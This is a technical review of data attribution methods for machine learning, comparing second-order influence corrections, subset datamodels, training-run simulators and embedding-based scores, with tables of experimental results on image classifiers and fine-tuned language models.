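Heo and colleagues build the set by repeatedly adding the example with the lowest value. The middle term raises the value of any example that resembles those already selected, which discourages redundant choices. The search is fast because the program keeps a running total of H_fδ_A, so each remaining candidate needs only one new product per step. Like other greedy searches, it is not guaranteed to find the best set.

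The first experiments selected training images from pools of 5,000 from MNIST and FashionMNIST. When few images were selected, the top-k rule with first-order influence picked from only a few classes, and networks trained on its selections did worse than those trained on random ones. Basu and colleagues' correction improved on first-order influence but still did worse than random selection at most selection sizes. With the interaction term, the selected images were spread about as evenly over the classes as a random sample, and networks trained on them had a lower test loss than those from any other method.

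Heo and colleagues ran a larger test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples. They fine-tuned the model on a random sample to obtain gradients. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 examples (5% of the pool) and fine-tuned the original model on those alone. They compared their method with three existing ones. LESS compares the directions of training and task gradients, while RDS+ and NV-Embed select examples whose representations resemble those of the task. The scores are averages over five runs.

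| Task | Random selection | Summed influence | With interaction term | Best of the three existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 | 58.44 (RDS+) |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 | 24.65 (RDS+) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 | 90.11 (LESS) |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 | 62.11 (LESS) |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 | 77.40 (LESS) |
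| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 | 71.75 (NV-Embed) |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 | 76.73 (LESS) |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 66.85 | 61.82 (NV-Embed) |

The interaction term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. On GSM8K it did worse than RDS+ and NV-Embed. On ECQA it did worse than NV-Embed and, by 0.02 points, LESS. Heo and colleagues suggest that picking near-copies of GSM8K's questions works especially well because the task is so narrow, with short problems and single whole-number answers. If so, penalising similarity can hurt results when the task has little variety.

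The comparison with summed influence is the most informative because the two methods use the same gradients and differ only in the interaction term. The average gap is 9.5 points, but half of it comes from GSM8K, where summed influence did extremely badly. Each method needs about 31 hours of GPU time in total, compared with 315 for LESS, and the greedy search adds only about 50 seconds per task.

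These results are better evidence that the term encourages useful variety than that it estimates effects accurately. The formula estimates the effect of adding a few examples to the data of an already trained model. In both experiments, the researchers instead trained on the selected examples alone, which is a far larger change than the formula describes.

### What cancellation hides

A group's members can have large effects in opposite directions. Choi and colleagues show that splitting such a group into parts can improve the estimate for the whole group.

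In the earlier regression with two parameters, five copies affect θ₁ and five other examples affect θ₂. Each set has a summed influence of +1 on its parameter, but removing both sets moves θ₁ by 10 and θ₂ by 1.11. If the target is θ₁ − θ₂, the summed influence of the whole group is zero, yet the target rises by 8.9. Rescaling the sum can't fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero. The two sets need different multipliers, but they can't be identified from the sum.

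Choi and colleagues sort a group's gradients into clusters and calculate the first-order shift δ_r for each cluster r. These shifts add up to the usual group estimate. They then give each cluster a weight α_r, so that the estimated shift is

δ = Σ_r α_r δ_r

and choose the weights that minimise

½ δᵀ(H − H_S)δ − δᵀ Σ_S g_i

Both H and H_S are Gauss–Newton matrices, with damping added to H. If δ could be any vector, the minimum would be the Newton step for these matrices. Restricting δ to a few directions leaves only a few weights to solve for. In the example, treating all ten examples as one cluster gives a weight of 2, and the predicted change in the target is still zero. With two clusters, the weights are 10 and 1.11, and the prediction is exact.

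Clusters in real data can differ greatly in size. In one random group of 6,000 MNIST images, the two clusters contained 5,997 and 3 images and had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. Across 100 such groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the R² of the predictions from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can evidently contribute much of the variation between random groups.

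R² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the variation in the true values. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls when the predictions are in the right order but the wrong size. The table gives the median R² over individual test examples in Choi and colleagues' tests on random groups, with the PBRF as the reference in place of retraining.

| Estimate | Dogfish, logistic regression, 30% removed | MNIST, small network, 10% removed | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9, 1% removed |
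|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | 0.862 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| One weight for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Two clusters | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Unrestricted shift | 0.990 | 0.999 | – |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a single weight accounts for nearly 90% of the improvement from the sum to two clusters, so most of the error there was in scale. The share on Dogfish is only about a third. Adding more clusters helped further, and R² on Dogfish rose to 0.983 with ten. Choi and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it ignores some of the curvature shared between clusters. It was nearly as good with two clusters but got worse with many.

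The spread of scores within a group may also indicate when its sum is unreliable. For random groups of 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between the variance of the members' scores and the squared error of their sum was 0.87 on Dogfish, 0.70 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. With half the data removed, all three correlations were below 0.15. The variance would also be misleading for duplicates. The five copies in the regression all have the same score, so the variance is zero, but their sum is too small by a factor of ten. Choi and colleagues' estimator handles this case correctly even with one cluster, because the copies need only one multiplier.

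The PBRF is a favourable benchmark for this method because the method minimises an approximation to the PBRF's objective. Strong damping also made the effects in the PBRF closer to additive. The damping added 50 times as much curvature as the training penalty on Dogfish, and about 1,000 times as much on MNIST.

### Which curvature is still missing

Among other criticisms, Heo and colleagues say that Basu and colleagues' approach has no comparable pairwise structure. This is only partly fair, because Basu and colleagues point out that their correction depends on pairs. In a linear model, the correction has a simple closed form, in which each pair's term is the product of the target's sensitivity to one example, that example's curvature, the cross-leverage of the two examples, and the other example's prediction error. However, the correction has no direct interpretation as the similarity of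 two examples' effects on the target.

Heo and colleagues also argue that the loss is a smooth function of a network's parameters, but that the parameters may not change smoothly as examples lose weight. That would make a second derivative of the parameter change unreliable. The concern is reasonable, but their own estimator relies on the first derivative of the same change. Both corrections multiply by H⁻¹ twice, so they are sensitive to errors in directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

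The experiments favour Heo and colleagues' method, with some qualifications. Heo and colleagues note that Basu and colleagues reported poor results on networks, but first-order influence did slightly worse in the same tests. In Heo and colleagues' own tests, Basu and colleagues' correction was unstable. Adding the correction to the interaction term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

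The mean example with a test point of 4 suggests a possible reason. The table applies each estimator, without damping, to the removal of both 10s. It also lists the curvature each estimator leaves out in general.

| Estimator | Parameter shift | Change in loss | Curvature it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | −1.00 | −1.00 | The group's training curvature and the target's curvature |
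| Basu and colleagues | −1.25 | −1.25 | The target's curvature, and part of the effect of losing the group's |
| Heo and colleagues | −1.00 | −0.50 | The group's training curvature |
| Choi and colleagues | −1.25 | −1.25 | The target's curvature, and the group's outside the cluster directions |
| Newton step with the exact target | −1.25 | −0.47 | Changes in training curvature as the parameters move |
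| Retraining | −1.25 | −0.47 | – |

Every estimator except retraining leaves out how the training curvature changes as the parameters move, but this makes no difference here because the losses are quadratic. Basu and colleagues' and Choi and colleagues' estimators give the exact parameter shift but predict the loss less accurately than the plain sum does. Combining the better shift with the interaction term doesn't fix this if the two corrections are simply added. The shift changes the linear term from −1 to −1.25 and the interaction term still adds 0.5, so the result is −0.75, which is further from the truth than Heo and colleagues' −0.5. The quadratic term has to use the corrected shift too, in which case it adds 0.78 and the estimate is −0.47.

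## Methods that score a whole subset at once

Some methods take a whole training subset as input and predict the outcome of training on it, whereas second-order estimators start with the influence of each example and correct the sum. As with a linear datamodel, the estimated effect of removing S is the prediction for D∖S minus the prediction for D.

Such a model can in principle represent any interaction. The difficulty is that there are far too many interactions to learn from data.

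### Counting the interactions

A dataset of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Determining a separate coefficient for each pair requires at least 499,500 retrained models, unless one assumes something about the structure of the coefficients. At 17 seconds per model, the time Ilyas and colleagues needed for CIFAR-10, this would take about 98 days on one processor, and determining the triples as well would take about 90 years.

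*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) reduces the number of combinations by treating predefined groups, instead of single examples, as the units of attribution. If the 1,000 examples come from 20 publishers, there are only 190 pairs of publishers and 1,140 triples. Retraining without one publisher captures every interaction among that publisher's documents, so their individual scores don't need to be added up. Interactions between publishers remain, for instance when two of them print the same agency report.

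This advantage depends on retraining, because putting a publisher's total gradient into the first-order formula gives the same sum as adding up its documents' influences. The choice of units also limits which effects can be measured, since runs that remove whole publishers don't show the effect of removing one author who wrote for several of them.

### Polynomials and kernels

A polynomial datamodel adds products to the linear one. If x_i is 1 when unit i is present and 0 when it isn't, the version with pairs is

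f ≈ w_0 + Σ_i w_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} w_ij x_i x_j

With 24 units, this has 301 coefficients. Adding triples raises the number to 2,325, and allowing interactions among up to six units raises it to 190,051.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, avoid listing the interactions. Their units are whole training tasks, and they assume that similar subsets of tasks lead to similar outcomes. For observed subsets A_1 to A_m, they predict

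f(A) ≈ Σ_k c_k exp(−γ d(A, A_k))

where d(A, A_k) is the number of units that belong to one subset but not the other. The constant γ determines how quickly an observed subset loses its bearing on others. Finding the weights c_k takes one regression with m unknowns, however many units there are.

This kernel model can represent interactions of any order, but it favours those among few units. The exponential is a product with one factor per unit, so the regression's penalty on an interaction is multiplied by a constant for each extra unit. With γ = 0.5 that constant is about four, so a six-way interaction needs much stronger support from the data than a pairwise one for the model to fit it.

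Zhang and colleagues also avoid most of the retraining. They approximate the network's outputs as linear in its parameters around a pre-trained starting point, calculate the gradients once, and fit the parameters for each subset with a small regression. The parameters still depend on the whole subset, so the estimated outcomes can contain interactions. The linear approximation had an average error between 0.4% and 2.4% in the four settings they tested.

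They then compared the predictions with the real outcomes for random subsets.

| Setting | Linear datamodel, rank correlation | Kernel datamodel, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment examples in a prompt | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin-flip examples in a prompt | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Ten robot-manipulation tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel was better on average in every setting, but some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. For modular addition, the kernel's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. The two prompt settings also involve no training, since the examples only appear in the input of a fixed language model.

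### Storing interactions as products

A tensor network datamodel assumes that the interactions follow a few simple patterns, which may involve many units at once. The simplest version that Heidari and colleagues propose, called CP, is a sum of R products:

f ≈ Σ_r Π_j (a_rj + b_rj x_j)

Each product has one factor per unit, and each factor has two numbers, so R products over d units require 2dR numbers. A function's CP rank is the smallest R that reproduces it exactly.

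Complementary and redundant data both have short descriptions in this form. If a model needs ten documents together to answer a question, the outcome is x_1 x_2 … x_10, a single product. If any one of ten reports is enough, the outcome is

1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2) … (1 − x_10)

which takes two products, or 40 numbers. Multiplying the brackets out gives 1,023 separate terms, up to an interaction among all ten reports. A polynomial limited to pairs or triples can't represent this rule exactly, but the product form can, because the rule only asks whether every report is missing.

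Heidari and colleagues prove the general version for complementary data. If each of m questions needs its own set of documents, the average accuracy has a CP rank of at most m, however many documents each question needs.

When a question has several steps and each step has alternative sources, the number of products can double with every step. A tensor train handles this case better because it goes through the units in a fixed order and passes only a short list of numbers from each unit to the next. Two numbers are enough if alternative sources for the same step are adjacent in the order. One records whether the steps so far have a source, and the other records whether the current step still lacks one.

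In the chained-arithmetic test with 24 blocks, each question depends on two steps, and three interchangeable blocks teach each step. Heidari and colleagues fitted every model to the same subsets and gave each a separate correction for the number of blocks present. The middle columns show the squared error on new subsets divided by the variance of the outcomes. The last column shows the typical error, in log-probability, when predicting the effect of removing all three blocks for a step.

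| Datamodel | 512 subsets observed | 1,024 subsets observed | Removing a whole step (1,024 observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of training runs barely reduced the linear model's error, so the error came from the model's form rather than a shortage of runs. The tensor train was fitted to only 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible subsets. Adding three-way terms to the polynomial made its predictions for whole-step removals worse, though its error on random subsets hardly changed. A random half of the blocks omits all three sources for a given step only one time in eight, and none of these halves resembles the full dataset with only those sources removed.

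The test favours tensor networks because the data follows their form almost exactly. Blocks that teach the same step contain identical examples, and Heidari and colleagues used their knowledge of which block teaches which step to propose an order for the tensor train. Someone with 24 real data sources may not know the right order. The low-rank assumption also isn't enough. A third tensor network, which arranges the units in a tree, had an error of 0.766 with 1,024 subsets, worse than the linear model's.

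### Simulating a training run

Subset models ignore the order of training. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, proposed predicting the whole course of a run instead. The input is the list of examples used at each step and the initial loss on one test example. The loss after step t is then

L_t = α_t L_{t−1} + β_t

The factor α_t multiplies the current loss, and β_t is added to the result. Each training example i has two learned numbers, A_i and B_i, whose sums over the batch used at step t are α_t and β_t, respectively. To estimate the effect of removing a group, one simulates the training run with and without it.

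The multiplicative factor makes an example's effect depend on the current loss. In the earlier case of three identical examples, each step cuts the test loss to a quarter, so setting A = 0.25 and B = 0 reproduces the run exactly. These settings also correctly predict that removing two copies raises the final loss by 0.117, whereas TracIn's scores for the first two copies added up to 0.469. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions are special cases of their simulator with α fixed at 1, which removes this dependence.

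The order of training examples matters in the simulator because scaling the loss and then shifting it gives a different result from shifting it first. Suppose one example halves the loss and another lowers it by 10. A loss of 100 ends at 40 if the halving comes first and at 45 if it comes second.

However, the simulator's only record of the run is the current loss, so it can't represent the case of the two web pages about the town's mayor, where the model needs both to answer. Training on the first page leaves the error at 1, so the simulator is in the same state as if the model had trained on neither page. It therefore predicts the same effect for the second page whether or not the model has trained on the first. Examples in the same batch don't interact either, because the simulator adds their factors together.

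The simulator has 2n parameters for each test example, where n is the number of training examples. Guu and colleagues learn these parameters from the test loss recorded during earlier runs. With one example per step, each training example must appear in at least two recorded steps, and they found 20n to 60n steps in total more than sufficient. A simulation then takes milliseconds.

In experiments on fine-tuning language models, the simulator had twice the rank correlation of existing methods and a 75% lower mean squared error. The correlation compares the predicted and actual final losses of different test examples. A simulator can achieve a high correlation by learning which test examples are hard, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effects of removing training data.

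### Pooling a group with attention

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, replace gradients with learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Their method, AirRep, uses a small language model to turn each text into 384 numbers. Let s_i be the product of the test example's embedding with that of training example i. The score of subset A is

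score(A) = Σ_A α_i s_i,  where α_i = exp(|s_i|) / Σ_A exp(|s_j|)

The weights α_i, called attention, add up to 1. They are largest for the examples with the strongest positive or negative link to the test example, and each weight depends on the other examples in the subset.

This produces diminishing returns. Suppose a subset has 1,000 examples, of which the relevant ones have s = 3 and the rest have s = 0. The subset's score is 0.06 with one relevant example, 0.51 with ten and 2.07 with a hundred. The score depends only on how each training example relates to the test example, not on how the training examples relate to each other. Two copies of one football report therefore get the same score as two pages that each supply half of an answer, if their values of s match.

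To train the embeddings, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each. They trained AirRep to give the higher score to whichever subset in a pair led to the lower test loss. The scores therefore rank subsets but don't estimate how large an effect removing one would have.

Across four instruction-tuning datasets, AirRep's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the outcomes of training on new subsets. The best competing method, a version of influence with compressed gradients, reached 0.18. Most of AirRep's gain came from training the embeddings. It still reached 0.20 with a plain average instead of attention, and a plain average ranks subsets of equal size exactly as a sum would. Sun and colleagues suggest that attention also improves the embeddings during training, so the rise from 0.20 to 0.26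 isn't purely a measure of interactions. The test subsets were also random, so few of them would have left out all the examples of one kind.

AirRep takes a lot of compute to train but little to score new examples. Sun and colleagues estimate that when AirRep is trained from scratch on about 100,000 examples, it catches up with compressed-gradient influence after 5.6 hours of GPU time, including training, when both have scored about 475,000 examples. With 24 hours, AirRep can process over 100 million examples and the gradient method about 2 million.

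### Measuring lost information

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) values a group by how much less certain the model's prediction would be without it. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The method approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance v as well as a value. The information lost by removing group S is

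½ log [v(D∖S) / v(D)]

The variance depends on the same kind of curvature matrix as the Newton step, so removing a group of near-duplicates has a large effect. For the five identical copies with a leverage of 0.18 each, if the target is the model's prediction for that same input, removing k copies multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 0.18k). Removing one copy loses 0.10 nats of information, and removing all five loses 1.15, more than twice the sum of the five single losses. When a set is built up from nothing, each copy adds less information than the one before, so a search for informative examples avoids collecting near-duplicates.

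The score doesn't estimate Δ(S). It has no sign, and in the Gaussian process the variance doesn't depend on the training labels, so a correctly labelled photo and a mislabelled copy get the same score. It therefore doesn't capture interactions that arise from labels, such as the one between the husky and the similar-looking wolf.

Calculating the information loss requires all the remaining data, so the paper also proposes a score that is easier to compute, information gain, which measures how much a subset would reduce the uncertainty if it were the only training data. Information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns, the condition for the 63% guarantee, although the paper states that it does to justify adding examples greedily. Suppose the prediction is the sum of two independent unknown quantities, each with a variance of 1, and each of two examples measures one of them with a noise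 variance of 0.01. Adding the first example gains 0.34 nats, and then adding the second gains another 1.97. The second gain is larger because the examples are complementary, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

In one test, the researchers added one of ten small patterns to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 images per pattern, and changed those images' labels, which taught the model to misclassify images with those patterns. For a test image with one of the patterns, the top 50 results from information loss included all the training images with the same pattern, while a Hessian-based influence method found 6% of them and TRAK found 1%. Ranking images by the similarity of their internal representations found 98.5%, so an additive ranking can also succeed here if it uses suitable features.

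Choosing a small training set depends more on avoiding redundancy. A network retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain classified 35.3% of test images correctly, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images chosen by influence. Influence did worse in large part because it picked too many images of some classes. Forcing it to balance the classes improved its results considerably, but information gain still did better. Information gain needs one pass over the training data to compute compressed gradients, which takes about as much computation as one epoch of training.

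### When a linear datamodel does as well

Heidari and colleagues also compared datamodels on less artificial data. In two tasks, they divided the training data into ten groups and retrained a simple classifier on all 1,024 subsets of those groups. The table gives the squared error on unobserved subsets as a share of the variance.

| Task | Subsets observed | Linear | Polynomial | Kernel | CP | Tensor train |
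|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 128 | 0.522 | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| News topics | 512 | 0.479 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Physical activity from phone sensors | 128 | 0.761 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.756 | 0.743 |
| Physical activity from phone sensors | 512 | 0.405 | 0.706 | 0.382 | 0.175 | 0.151 |

The large gap for news topics probably reflects how the groups were formed. Each group holds articles on a single topic, and two of the four topics have only two groups each. For each of these two topics, a random subset leaves out both groups a quarter of the time, so the classifier has no training examples of that topic, which rarely happens when data is removed in practice.

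When only 128 subsets were available, the linear model did nearly as well as the tensor networks on the sensor data, but every model left most of the variance unexplained. With 512 subsets, the tensor networks moved far ahead. The similar results at 128 therefore don't mean that the interactions were small.

Heidari and colleagues had a similar shortage of data when they fitted datamodels to 800 language model prompts, each containing four of 500 candidate examples. The best nonlinear model's error was about 10% lower than the linear model's on coin-flip questions and 7% lower on arithmetic word problems. However, 800 prompts contain at most 4,800 of the 124,750 possible pairs of examples. No method could have measured most of the interactions directly, so the small gap is little evidence of their size.

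The linear model also came close to the tensor train when Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on groups of news articles. They estimated each group's Banzhaf value, which is its average contribution over all subsets of the other groups. The median relative error was 0.170 for the linear model and 0.163 for the tensor train. A tie is expected here because a linear fit to uniformly random subsets converges to the Banzhaf values however strong the interactions are. For Shapley values, which weight the subsets differently, the errors were 0.356 for the linear model and 0.329 for the tensor train.

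For some decisions, even a poor model of interactions is good enough. Heidari and colleagues used each datamodel for the 24 blocks to pick the best set of three for each of ten types of question. With 1,024 observed subsets, the linear model chose a set that covered every required step for eight types. The tensor train also succeeded on eight, although its error on random subsets was about a tenth of the linear model's. The polynomial with triples and the kernel succeeded on all ten.

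The choice of metric can also hide the kernel model's advantage over the linear model. On a version of the test with eight blocks, the kernel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with retraining outcomes. Reducing the same kernel model to one Shapley value per block and summing those values, as the LDS requires, lowered the correlation to 0.39, close to the linear model's 0.34.

Fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model gave less clear results. The fine-tuning data linked five sports to five kinds of music, in ten groups. On new subsets, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance, the polynomial with pairs 57%, and a CP model 67%. The measurements came from only 88 distinct subsets, and the CP result depended on the fitting procedure. When Heidari and colleagues fitted the CP model from eight starting points and kept the best fit, the average variance explained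 fell to 62%. Averaging the predictions from all eight fits raised it to 72%.

One experiment measured the total size of the interactions without fitting a nonlinear model. It divided arithmetic problems into eight groups by length, two for each length, and trained a separate model on each of the 256 subsets of these groups. The best linear function left about 66% of the variance in accuracy unexplained at one point during training, and about 22% by the end. The two groups with the longest problems were complementary around the time the model learned to solve such problems, and redundant by the end. The interactions might have been smaller with a smoother target than accuracy, such as the log-odds.
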